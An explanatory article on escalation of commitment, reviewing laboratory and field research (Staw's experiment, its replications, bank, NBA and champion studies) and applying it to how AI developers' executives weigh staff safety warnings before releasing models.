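# Leaders' Escalation of Commitment and Ignored Internal Warnings at AI Developers

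## Escalation of commitment and the decision to release an AI system

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a chosen course of action after bad news about it. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the mid-1970s, in settings that include bank lending, hiring and professional basketball. It matters for AI developers because their leaders sometimes have to decide whether to release a product that their own staff have warned about. A leader who has promised that product in public, or whose fortune depends on it, may weigh the warning differently from someone with nothing at stake. Evidence on this comes from accident inquiries, sworn testimony, court filings and a large body of research, though most of the research is from other industries.

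### The basic terms

*Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry by Kelly and Milkman, gives the example of an employee who performs badly. Her manager can either pay for more training or fire and replace her. Suppose the manager chose her over other candidates and has already spent $20,000 on training her. That $20,000 is a sunk cost, which means money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. It is gone whether she stays or leaves, so it should not affect the manager's decision.

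The manager also has a personal stake, meaning the reputation, money, control or publicly stated position that a leader stands to lose if a project stops. In this case, it is a reputation for judging people well. If a team leader reports that the employee's mistakes are reaching customers, that is a risk warning, meaning a message from staff, auditors or advisers that a project may fail or cause harm. The manager is escalating if they book another course mainly to avoid admitting a bad hire.

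More training might still be the right decision. Kelly and Milkman reserve the term "escalation of commitment" for cases where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise. Two of their explanations for why people continue anyway depend on having made the original choice. People want to justify that choice to themselves, because failure threatens their sense of competence, and to others, who tend to punish inconsistency. Another explanation, loss aversion, depends less on who made the choice. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they take unwise risks to avoid accepting a loss. This could also affect a successor who inherits a failing project.

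### How a release decision is made

Large AI developers publish the rules under which they release their most capable models. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include some plan for internal or external oversight, and nine include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. The details differ, but usually product leaders propose a release, safety staff test the model, a review body advises, an executive decides and a board oversees. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, names who does what. The company was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it reported in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity.

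A developer's rules can exclude a warning before testing begins if they don't cover the proposed release or the feared harm. OpenAI's framework covers releases with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tester's fear that a chatbot will deepen the distress of lonely users is a legitimate warning, but the framework does not cover it. OpenAI says that its other safety work addresses many less severe harms.

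For releases that the rules do cover, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a report. A second report describes the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain despite them. Anything staff leave out of these reports or soften may never reach the people above them. A University of Delaware article on escalation research describes two studies that make this plausible, though neither concerned an AI company. In one, managers often reinforced a chief executive's failing strategy because they feared disagreeing openly. In the other, a hospital's culture of optimism led employees to dismiss evidence of mistakes.

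The reports then go to the review body, which at OpenAI is an internal group of company leaders. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Under the framework, the group tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for most launches, but it can turn a staff member's "do not release this" into "release this with a filter". The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, so the people who advise against a launch may have been appointed by the person who wants it.

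The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The executive can reject the group's advice or decide without it; in OpenAI's words, the group has no power to "filibuster". Researchers call a decision maker's failure to hear a risk warning, or choice to ignore or overrule it, the deaf effect, and it does the most damage at this step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also requires a record of why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. The record does not prevent a bad decision, but a board, or later a court, can compare it with what the executive knew.

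Finally, a committee of OpenAI's directors can review release decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. However, the framework does not require the committee's approval for every launch. If directors hear about a dispute only from the executive who won it, they have little information to act on.

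Staff can also bypass this chain. Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the review group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. Anthropic (2026) has expanded its reporting channels and opened a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations of its policy. These channels centre on breaches of the rules, so they are less suited to an engineer who thinks a release satisfies every rule but is still dangerous.

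### Four conditions for calling a case escalation

A harmful release that followed a warning is not automatically a case of escalation. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The leader has a personal tie to an earlier choice, for example by having picked the project or promised it in public.
2. Bad news about that choice comes from someone in a position to know.
3. The leader's commitment continues or grows after the bad news.
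4. A person without the stake, holding the same information, would have decided otherwise.

Emails, minutes and testimony can often settle the first three. The fourth is harder to settle because it concerns something that did not happen. Without it, every leader who persisted would be judged by the outcome, as a case of escalation if the project went wrong and as determined if it succeeded.

The fourth condition also helps answer an old objection to the field. The management scholar Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that information can show a project to be failing only if the decision maker already has a credible criterion to judge it by. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues point out in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* that researchers had never explained how a situation could be both "failing" and "uncertain". Comparing two people with the same information avoids much of this problem,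 because nobody has to prove that the project was failing, only that the stake changed the decision. But the condition also narrows the concept. Kelly and Milkman's definition would include a successor who keeps funding a hopeless project because so much money has already gone into it. The fourth condition excludes this case if anyone in the job would have done the same, because the original leader's personal stake then doesn't explain the decision.

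Experiments can establish the fourth condition because they include people who face the same decision without having made the original choice. In the design that the organizational psychologist Barry Staw used in 1976, all participants read the same bad news about the same investment, but the researcher randomly assigns them either to make the original choice or to inherit it. With enough participants, the two groups are otherwise alike in every way that matters. Suppose that 60 of 100 choosers continue, compared with 40 of 100 inheritors. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 20 of the 60 choosers continued because they had made the original choice, but even a perfect experiment could not identify which ones.

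A single case covers one leader and one decision, with no comparison group. Two careful readings of it can differ widely, as they do for Expo 86, the 1986 world's fair in Vancouver. The fair's projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss eventually passed $300 million. William Bennett, the premier of British Columbia, had proposed the fair and kept backing it. Staw and Jerry Ross treated it as a textbook case of escalation, in which Bennett had tied his career so closely to the project that withdrawing might have meant losing office.

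Bennett gave a different account when Radzicki and colleagues interviewed him. He said the fair was meant to attract international attention, tourists and Pacific trade, and to leave the city with lasting infrastructure. Judged by those goals, an operating loss was acceptable and not a sign of failure. But Bennett also had the most to justify, and people rationalizing a costly choice can be expected to give reasons like these. Both readings fit the same budget figures. To tell which is right, we would need to know how a premier with no history in the project would have acted on those figures, and no archive records that.

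Some cases offer a better comparison than Expo 86 for judging whether prior commitment swayed a leader's decision. A successor may have read the same file and stopped the project, colleagues who knew as much but had less to lose may have voted the other way, or the leader may have written down in advance what result would end the project. The person who gave the warning is a weaker comparison, because a safety tester can be as attached to a finding as an executive is to a product.

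### Decisions that resemble escalation

An executive who overrules her staff on a first decision may be reckless, but she has no earlier commitment to escalate. A manager who hires a candidate against the interviewers' advice, for example, could escalate only later, by keeping the employee on after two bad reviews. The distinction is harder to make in AI because a launch is seldom the first commitment. By then the company has paid to train the model and may have announced a date. Ignoring a warning can show escalation only if the warning came after the leader took a public position; an earlier warning is evidence about the original judgment. According to Kelly and Milkman, people grow more reluctant to stop as a project nears completion, partly because finishing becomes a goal in itself, separate from the money already spent. Release decisions come near the end of a project, so a newcomer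 would also feel some of the pressure to go ahead.

Reasonable disagreement about risk is harder to distinguish from escalation, because most warnings about AI systems concern harms that may or may not occur. In the laboratory study *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, participants had repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others received ambiguous feedback, and half of each group had a standard for judging it. Then everyone received bad news. Those who had received ambiguous feedback escalated their spending, while those who had received clear feedback did not. Having a standard weakened the effect. The result supports Bowen's view that people can persist because they do not yet know what the evidence means, even when they have no need to protect their pride.

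Radzicki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a computer model of a project manager. The simulated manager regularly updates the expected benefits and costs by combining the first estimates with what the project has delivered and used so far, and its willingness to reinvest depends on those expectations. An optimistic first estimate therefore loses influence only gradually. The manager makes no error at any step, yet its behaviour is what an observer would call escalation. The model shows that such behaviour is possible without bias, but it does not show how often real managers behave that way.

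AI developers' policies partly address the problem of ambiguity by setting test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. An executive who approves a model despite such a score has less room to claim honest disagreement. At OpenAI, however, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also involves what the company calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which brings back some of the ambiguity. This judgment can also favour caution, and OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

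Competition and money can also produce a release that looks like escalation. If a rival is about to launch, a newly appointed chief executive might overrule the same warning for the same reason, in which case the fourth condition fails. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The company must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. An executive who used that clause would be following a policy, even if the policy was unwise.

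Money can be an ordinary incentive, such as a revenue target that would affect anyone in the job equally, or a personal stake, as when a founder's wealth depends on one product. Leaders often have both, and their emails may not reveal which one influenced a decision. The difference affects the choice of remedy. Kelly and Milkman recommend giving the decision to someone who did not make the original choice, which could remove a leader's need to justify the past but would not relieve the pressure of a rival's launch date.

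## Laboratory experiments on personal responsibility

### Staw's experiment

In Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played the financial officer of Adams & Smith, a fictional company whose profits had been falling for a decade. The company's directors wanted to give an extra $10 million for research and development to either the consumer products division or the industrial products division. Staw randomly assigned half of the students to choose the division and briefly justify their choice in writing. The other half learned that a previous financial officer had already chosen.

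The story then jumped five years ahead. Half of each group read that the funded division had kept losing money while the other had recovered, and the rest read the opposite. Every student then had $20 million to divide between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw recorded how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million. The averages for the four groups were:

| | Bad results | Good results |
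|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Student inherited the choice | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave the division $3.64 million more than students who had inherited that choice. After good results, they gave only $0.83 million more. The second gap is needed to judge whether bad news made the choosers more committed, because they might favour their own division however it performs. The $2.81 million difference between the gaps is the part that appears only when someone has both made the choice and seen it fail. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a full replication of Staw's experiment has to reproduce it.

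The averages show only how far the choosers' funding decisions differed from those of the inheritors, whom *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) regards as more or less impartial. $13.07 million was not necessarily too much, since a struggling division might need more research money than a healthy one.

### Why choosers might invest more

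Staw's own explanation was self-justification, which derives from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. A student who thinks of herself as a capable manager learns that the division she picked lost money. More funding could help the division recover, which would resolve the conflict by showing that she had been right. A student who inherited the decision from someone else has no such conflict.

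The main rival explanation is that choosers see the bad results as their own losses. Glen Whyte proposed it in 1986, drawing on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In that theory, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose a manager is $10 million down. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing brings an even chance of recovering everything or of losing $20 million in total. The expected loss is $10 million either way. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that the felt size of a loss grows roughly as the amount raised to the power 0.88. Leaving aside how the theory treats probabilities, the two options then compare as follows:

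- Stopping: $10^{0.88} \approx 7.6$
- Continuing: $0.5 \times 20^{0.88} \approx 7.0$

The manager continues because continuing hurts less than stopping. A newcomer who does not count the first $10 million as a personal loss sees an even chance of winning or losing $10 million. Most people refuse that bet because a loss weighs about twice as much to them as an equal gain.

Self-justification and loss framing both predict Staw's result, but only loss framing predicts that a successor would also escalate if they came to see the company's past spending as their own loss. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary. Self-justification is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though it may be one of several.

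Even with random assignment, choosers may invest more because they prefer their division, which would weaken the theory. Every chooser ends up with the division they judged better, while many inheritors would have picked the other one. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier work from their own laboratory in which this difference in preference accounted for some of the extra investment. Similarly, a founder who still believes in a product for the reasons they started it would look much like a founder protecting their pride. Staw's good-results groups partly address this problem, since a mere preference should also show up there. But good results may persuade everyone to like a division, hiding a preference that bad results would reveal.

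### Attempts to repeat the result

Within two years, Staw and Frederick Fox ran a version with several rounds of investment. Participants who had made the initial choice themselves committed more at first, but the difference faded in later rounds. In 2022, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt studied whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. The first of their two experiments found no evidence that the effect was stable over time, according to the entry for Staw's original experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in FORRT's catalogue of replications. If the effect does fade, personal responsibility would matter most just after the first bad news and less in a dispute that lasts for months.

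Other researchers did not find the effect. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the group expected to escalate most, people who had made the original choice and then received bad results. Some participants cut the division's funding, and others split the money about equally. However, the study had no comparison group of people who had inherited the choice. If those people would have cut the funding further, an equal split could still have been escalation in Staw's sense.

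The clearest failure to replicate Staw's result was *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021). The researchers translated Staw's materials into Polish, ran all four groups online and analysed 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. Responsibility had no detectable effect on funding, either alone or in combination with bad results, and its estimated share of the variation was zero to three decimal places. Participants gave somewhat more money to whichever division had done well. Białek and colleagues describe this as consistent with Staw's results, but Staw's participants gave more, on average, to the failing division.

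Staw's choosers had to write a short justification of their first decision, but the Polish experiment dropped this step. Białek and colleagues reasoned that Staw's hypothesis did not depend on it and that writing might simply make people remember the facts better. But writing down reasons may also be what makes people feel they have to defend a choice they made by clicking on a screen. The experiment also did not check whether participants had understood the story, although the researchers removed anyone who finished in less than 200 seconds or took more than 3,000. The sample was large enough to detect a modest difference between two halves of the participants, but only about half of them saw bad results, and an interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference.

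Schultze and colleagues kept the written justification in their German version of the Adams & Smith case. In three experiments, they did find a gap between choosers and inheritors after bad results. The table compares these gaps with Staw's. Amounts are in millions, out of an available 20 million, in dollars for Staw and euros for the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Choosers | Inheritors | Gap |
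|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw, bad-results groups | about 120 | 13.07 | 9.43 | 3.64 |
| Schultze and colleagues, second experiment | 204 | 10.00 | 8.56 | 1.44 |
| Schultze and colleagues, third experiment | 164 | 11.48 | 8.66 | 2.82 |
| Schultze and colleagues, fourth experiment | 204 | 10.05 | 7.74 | 2.31 |

Weighted by sample size, the three German gaps average about €2.1 million, well below Staw's figure. Responsibility accounted for 3%, 10% and 8% of the variation in funding, so most of the variation had other causes. Because everyone in these three experiments received bad results, the experiments confirm the gap in the left-hand column of Staw's table but can't test the interaction between responsibility and results. The first German experiment did include good results, with a smaller budget of €8 million. In that experiment, choosers with bad results did not invest the most if they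 had first been asked to request further information. Among choosers who could not request information, those with bad results invested €4.72 million and those with good results €3.68 million.

The most recent test, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (June 2025), found partial support for Staw's claims about personal responsibility. Its replications were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Preregistration prevents researchers from searching through many analyses for one that gives the expected answer.

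These studies weaken Staw's claim without overturning it. Having made a choice probably makes people somewhat more willing to fund it after bad news, but the effect is smaller than Staw found and can disappear with small changes to the procedure. The studies do not support the belief that anyone who starts a project will keep funding it when it goes badly. An investigator looking at an AI company could not infer escalation merely because the same executive started a project and approved its release.

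### How choosers read information

In Staw's experiment, the bad news was a set of financial accounts. Leaders usually also receive forecasts, expert opinions and staff reports, and they can favour a project by not asking for unwelcome information, or by asking for it and then finding fault with it.

Schultze and colleagues found two problems with a 1987 experiment by Edward Conlon and Judi McLean Parks that researchers had cited for years as proof that people avoid unwelcome information. In the experiment, participants who had made a losing choice preferred information about the project's past to information about its future, which Conlon and Parks interpreted as a way of defending the original decision. But each group had only 12 people, and the item these participants chose most often was a report explaining why earlier research projects had succeeded or failed. When Schultze and colleagues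 asked a separate group to rate the items, this report ranked as the most useful for making a good decision, so choosing it was not a sign of defensiveness.

The researchers then repeated the test with far more people and found no such bias. Before dividing the money, participants in the second experiment could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of them for further funding and half against. The researchers tried to make participants who had made the original choice defensive by telling them that their photograph and decisions would appear in a presentation at a scientific conference. Even so, both they and the other participants read almost equal numbers of reports from each side.

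The difference between choosers and inheritors appeared in how they judged what they had read. In the third experiment, participants picked four of eight reports and rated each for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise on a scale from 0 to 10. A neutral group of 20 people, who had no investment decision to make, also rated reports. Inheritors' ratings were similar to this group's, but choosers' ratings leaned towards further funding by an average of 0.4 points per report, because they rated favourable reports more highly, critical reports less highly, or both.

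The fourth experiment gave everyone two favourable and two critical reports, and varied how well each side was argued. One weak report, for example, cited a lack of stimulus from the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. Choosers' ratings again leaned further towards funding than inheritors' did, by 0.48 points. This time, however, only the inheritors' ratings differed reliably from the neutral group's, leaning towards withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues suggest that the neutral group had rated the critical reports slightly higher to begin with, which would shift both groups' differences from it. Unless this is corrected for, the experiment does not establish whether responsibility makes people too lenient or its absence makes them too harsh.

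In both experiments, adjusting for these ratings reduced the link between responsibility and funding by about a third, so the ratings statistically explain only part of the gap. Because the researchers could randomly assign responsibility but not bias, the evidence that bias affected funding is weaker than the evidence that responsibility did. Strong critical reports reduced funding to €7.73 million, from €9.65 million when the reports were weak, and the choosers responded to report quality about as much as the inheritors.

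A leader at an AI company can therefore ask for critical safety reports, read them all and still judge them unfairly without being aware of it. A record that the reports reached the executive who decides on a release would not show that the executive judged them fairly. It would be more useful to know whether the executive criticised methods in an unfavourable test that he or she would have accepted in a favourable one. The bias in these experiments was small, so it is most likely to change a decision when the evidence is fairly balanced. The effect of report quality is encouraging for staff, because well-argued warnings influenced even people who had reason to resist them. However, these participants read reports from anonymous experts, and experiments with auditors' warnings more closely resemble a dispute inside a company.

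### Ego threat and reputation

If self-justification contributes to escalation, people should escalate more when bad news reflects badly on them. Researchers use the term "ego threat" for information that implies the decision maker was wrong or incompetent. Making a choice does not always create much ego threat. An executive can much more easily admit the failure of a minor experiment they approved than of a product they announced as the company's future.

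In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) used a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research to compare ego threat with many other proposed causes of escalation, and to compare the theories behind them. A meta-analysis puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger studies more weight. Sleesman and colleagues concluded that a strong ego threat was "one of the most powerful drivers" of escalation, and that the desire to save face and protect a reputation also appeared to be strong. For an AI company, this suggests paying more attention to who would be embarrassed by a reversal than to who signed the first approval.

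The review's averages may be inflated, because journals have tended to publish positive results more readily than failures. The review also appeared nine years before the failed Polish replication, so it could not include that result. Its comparison between causes is somewhat more reliable than its estimate of any one effect's size, provided that publication bias inflated all the effects to a similar extent.

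Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017), in *Pride before the fall*, tested the role of reputation more directly. They first measured overconfidence by comparing how sure participants were of their answers to a general knowledge quiz with how accurate those answers were. In the first study, 105 students three times considered investing €1,000 in a company, as the expected return fell from €1,300 to €1,030 and then to €860. They expected to have to justify their decisions to a group they had just met.

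Most of these students became less willing to invest, with average willingness falling from 76% to 36% and then to 27%. But in the third round, when investing no longer made financial sense, the more confident students were more willing to continue than the less confident ones, regardless of their accuracy. In a second study, 121 students privately made a decision like the one in Staw's experiment, and this pattern disappeared. If anything, confident students gave slightly less to the failing division, though that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left gender out of the analysis.

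These two studies differed in more than publicity, so Ronay and colleagues experimentally varied whether decisions were public in two more studies, with 108 and 380 participants. Across all four, overconfidence was associated with escalation when decisions were public but not when they were private. The researchers attribute this to concern for reputation. They measured confidence rather than assigning it, so some other trait of confident people could be responsible. The result still matters for company leaders, because they make many of their commitments in public and, as Ronay and colleagues note, overconfident people tend to emerge as leaders in small groups.

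### The limits of student role-play

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students making decisions about imaginary money. Some researchers have recruited more experienced people. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, for example, ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that having once persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having once abandoned a promising one. Technology executives usually have plenty of such experience, which students encountering Adams & Smith for the first time lack.

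The artificial setting could make the effect of responsibility look too small. Schultze and colleagues paid participants €5 whatever they decided, and nobody lost a job or a reputation if the division failed. Even the inheritors felt fairly responsible for the funded division's future, with average ratings between 6.0 and 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 in the four experiments, compared with 8.2 to 8.5 for the choosers. An outside director and a founder may differ much more in how responsible they feel.

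The laboratory setting could also make the effect look too large. Students in these experiments decide alone, with no colleagues to argue with, no board to answer to and no time to reconsider. Real executives may know enough about their business to recognise a failing project. They also often see results month after month, and Staw and Fox found that the effect faded when people received repeated results. The experiments don't show whether these influences outweigh the greater stakes that executives face.

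Staw's design varies whether a person made the original decision, but not whether that person owns shares, controls the company or has promised a launch date. The bad news in his experiment is about lost revenue, whereas a safety warning is usually about harm to other people that has not yet happened. An executive might take such a warning more seriously than poor financial results because lives are at risk, or less seriously because no loss has occurred yet.

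## Field studies of leaders, investments and project champions

Field studies follow executives who decide about real loans, acquisitions and products. Researchers can't randomly assign some executives to make a decision and others to inherit it, so they look for events, such as a retirement, that put someone new in charge of an earlier decision. They then try to rule out other differences between the executive who left and the successor.

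### When the person who chose leaves

Bank executives have some discretion over when to admit that a loan has gone bad. They can set aside money for the expected loss (a provision) and later write the loan off as uncollectible. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs. The study also checked whether executives were losing their jobs because of bad loans, which would have reversed cause and effect, and found no sign of it.

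Personal responsibility would produce this pattern, but so would the newcomers' self-interest. A new executive can blame early losses on a predecessor, and later profits will look better by comparison. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* examines Indian banks whose chief executives leave only because they reach retirement age, so the state of the bank can't explain the departure. Incoming chief executives still raised provisions and cut lending, and the banks' share prices then fell. The change of leader itself therefore seems to matter. It is less clear whether the old leaders had been too lenient or the new ones were too harsh. Schultze and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they compared choosers and inheritors with neutral raters.

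Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found a similar pattern in recently acquired divisions. When the chief executive changed, a company became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss or one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65. This matters because a failed acquisition might force a chief executive to resign, but it wouldn't explain a retirement due to age.

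In *CEO Investment Cycles*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Pan, Wang and Weisbach found that American companies shed more assets in a chief executive's early years and invested more in the later ones, whatever the reason the previous one had left. Some of the sales in Weisbach's earlier study may be part of this cycle. The cycle could itself reflect leaders' attachment to their own projects, or new strategies and a wish to start afresh.

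The two leaders may also simply have believed different things. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, raise this objection to the bank study and to two others. In one, supervisors' evaluations of employees depended on whether the supervisors had originally hired them. In the other, entrepreneurs who had started their businesses invested more in them than entrepreneurs who had bought theirs. People who hire someone or found a company usually think well of their choice, and if they revise that opinion slowly, their behavior can look like escalation, as it did in Radzicki and colleagues' computer model.

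Camerer and Weber also describe what economists call an agency problem, in which escalation can be good for a manager and bad for the company. Suppose that finishing a project costs another $10 million and brings a 30% chance of earning $20 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing. The company should stop, because it would be paying $10 million for an expected $6 million. But if the manager who chose the project will lose their job when it stops, finishing gives them a 30% chance of keeping it.

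If agency problems cause most escalation, companies managed by their owners should show less of it, since owners lose their own money and have no employer to impress. The study of entrepreneurs gives some reason to doubt this, because founders invested more than people who had bought their firms, although both groups were owners. A founder who controls an AI company funded mostly by outside investors differs from both groups, having an owner's power but bearing only part of the losses.

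### Basketball teams and their draft picks

Professional basketball is useful for studying escalation because teams record every player's performance and playing time. Each year, teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in a draft. Early picks are scarce and expensive, and some turn out badly.

Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, tested whether teams gave early picks more playing time than their performance justified. They studied players from the first two rounds of the 1980–1986 drafts and adjusted for on-court performance, injuries, trades and position. Players played about 23 more minutes in their second season for each place earlier they were drafted. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, calculate that this gives the first pick about 638 more minutes than the twenty-ninth, in a league where players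 rarely exceed 3,000 minutes a season. Staw and Hoang also found that teams kept early picks longer.

Camerer and Weber expected this effect to disappear under closer analysis. The worst teams tend to pick first, so an early pick may play a lot because his team has no good substitute. A team may also play a famous newcomer because fans buy tickets to see him. Draft position may also reflect talent that a player's statistics do not yet show. Camerer and Weber collected data on 229 players from the 1986–1991 drafts, along with statistics for their substitutes and an outside analyst's pre-draft rankings.

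Their main test had two stages. They first predicted each player's performance from his earlier performance, his draft position and other factors. They then used the prediction to explain his playing time:

$$\text{minutes} = a + b\,\hat{P} + c\,D + \text{other factors}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is predicted performance and $D$ is draft position. $\hat{P}$ already includes whatever draft position reveals about talent, so $c$ would be zero if teams used draft position only as information. It would be negative if they favoured their expensive picks, because a higher $D$ means a later pick. The table gives the extra minutes per season for each place earlier in the draft.

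| Analysis | Second season | Fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 23 | 14 |
| Camerer and Weber, using Staw and Hoang's method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, using predicted performance | 14 | 2 |

The remaining effect was roughly half the original size and statistically significant only in the second and third seasons. Even that might not be escalation. The method assumes that teams correctly judge how much draft position reveals about talent, but teams may be slow to revise a high opinion of a player. The team that drafts a player is also likely to be the one that overrated him most. Similarly, a chief executive who backs an AI product that other companies passed over could be the one who overrated it most.

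Trades allow the closest comparison in these data to Staw's between people who made a decision and people who inherited it. A team that trades for a player did not spend the draft pick on him, so his draft position should matter less to that team. Camerer and Weber added this comparison to their analysis, but it did not help explain the effect.

Later studies disagree about whether the effect exists. Leeds and colleagues compared players picked just before and just after the cutoff between the first and second rounds of the draft. These players should be about equally talented, but teams commit much more to the first-round picks. Since 1995, first-round picks have received guaranteed three-year contracts on a fixed pay scale, while second-round picks negotiate smaller deals that often carry no guarantee. The researchers found little or no jump in playing time at the cutoff. However, their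 method detects only a sudden change there, and would miss a preference that declines smoothly from the first pick to the last.

A similar comparison in American football did find a jump. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* estimates that, near the same line, a 10% larger charge against a team's salary limit led to 2.7 more games started, although the first-round players were no more productive. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes basketball research that used salary instead of draft position. The better-paid of two equally good players got slightly more time on court.

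Teams probably overuse expensive players a little, though the estimate depends heavily on the method. Camerer and Weber found even a small effect surprising, because anyone can watch a player fail and there is little room for self-serving judgment. An AI release decision leaves much more room for it. But these studies measure what an organization paid, and a coach, a general manager and an owner may all have had a say in the pick, so the studies are better evidence about sunk costs than about any one leader's personal stake.

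### Overconfident chief executives

Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015), in *Making the same mistake all over again*, studied what chief executives do after clear evidence that they were wrong. Companies often publish forecasts of their own earnings, and the actual figure later shows how far off the forecast was. According to Chen in INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, the research covered more than 300 chief executives over 15 years and measured overconfidence by their media portrayal, their recent success, and whether they held on to stock options that they could have cashed in at a profit.

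The more overconfident the chief executive, the less the company's forecasts improved after an error. This difference was greater for longer-range forecasts. Chen's explanation is that a long interval between forecast and result makes it easier to blame an error on outside events. Less confident chief executives were also more likely than overconfident ones to stop issuing forecasts after a large mistake.

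This is failure to learn from feedback, which is related to escalation but different, because a chief executive can keep making poor forecasts without being committed to any particular project. The researchers also could not assign overconfidence at random, and holding on to options may reflect inside knowledge of good prospects rather than overconfidence. The finding about time is still relevant to safety warnings. An earnings forecast can be checked within months, but a warning that a model might help someone build a weapon may go years without being confirmed or refuted, which gives an overconfident leader more opportunity to explain it away.

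### Champions and antagonists

A champion promotes a project inside an organization, finds it resources and protects it from cancellation. The idea comes from Donald Schon's Harvard Business Review article *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), which discussed resistance to new inventions in companies and the American military. *Progress and Peril in the Championing Process* (Mirza, Pinsonneault and Tamblyn, 2008) quotes his best-known line, "the new idea either finds a champion or dies". Schon's champions were engineers who risked their standing for an invention that others had resisted.

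Much of the later research kept this favourable view. In *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations* (2018), Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues reviewed 85 articles about champions. Twenty of the articles listed enthusiasm for new technology as a characteristic of champions, and 16 listed great confidence in their own mission and abilities. The reviewers noted a lack of research on negative traits such as narcissism.

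Markham (2000), in *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior*, tested whether champions choose strong projects. The champions came from general management, marketing, production and customer service. Research staff saw them as acting politically. Champions found resources for their projects and protected them from termination, but they were as likely to support weak projects as strong ones. A company can therefore learn little about a project's quality from a champion's support, although that support makes the project harder to stop.

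Markham also studied antagonists, people who oppose a project. They seemed to respond to the presence of a champion, and Markham describes their role as friendly opposition. They did not appear to affect a project's resources or its termination, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few vocal sceptics will keep a company safe. But the study may have missed some of their influence. If antagonists speak up mainly against projects with powerful champions, the champions' influence could hide theirs.

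Champions can also shape the evidence about their own projects. Mirza and colleagues followed a doctor they call Burt Newman as he built a shared electronic record system for agencies serving poor people in a North American city. He needed a software platform quickly, so he consulted colleagues and went ahead despite opposition from an influential physician. He said he worked with people who "didn't resist". In a later survey, 90% of users said the system benefited their work, but every question in one survey the researchers examined leaned towards a positive answer.

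Newman's methods had advantages, because he had one year for a project planned for at least two, and waiting for everyone to agree might have ended it. But the consultation and surveys let him defend the decision against criticism while giving his critics little chance to change it. An AI company's safety review could have the same weakness if the team that wants the launch chooses the testers and writes the questions.

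### Collective belief and the exit champion

The management researcher Isabelle Royer wrote the best-known account of champions who keep bad projects alive, *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003). It begins with SelectaVision, a videodisc player from the American electronics company RCA. Some experts already considered the technology obsolete when RCA built its first prototype in 1970, and by 1977 all of RCA's competitors had abandoned videodisc research. RCA launched the player anyway in 1981. Despite a poor response, it kept developing new models and investing in production until it gave up in 1984, after 14 years and $580 million.

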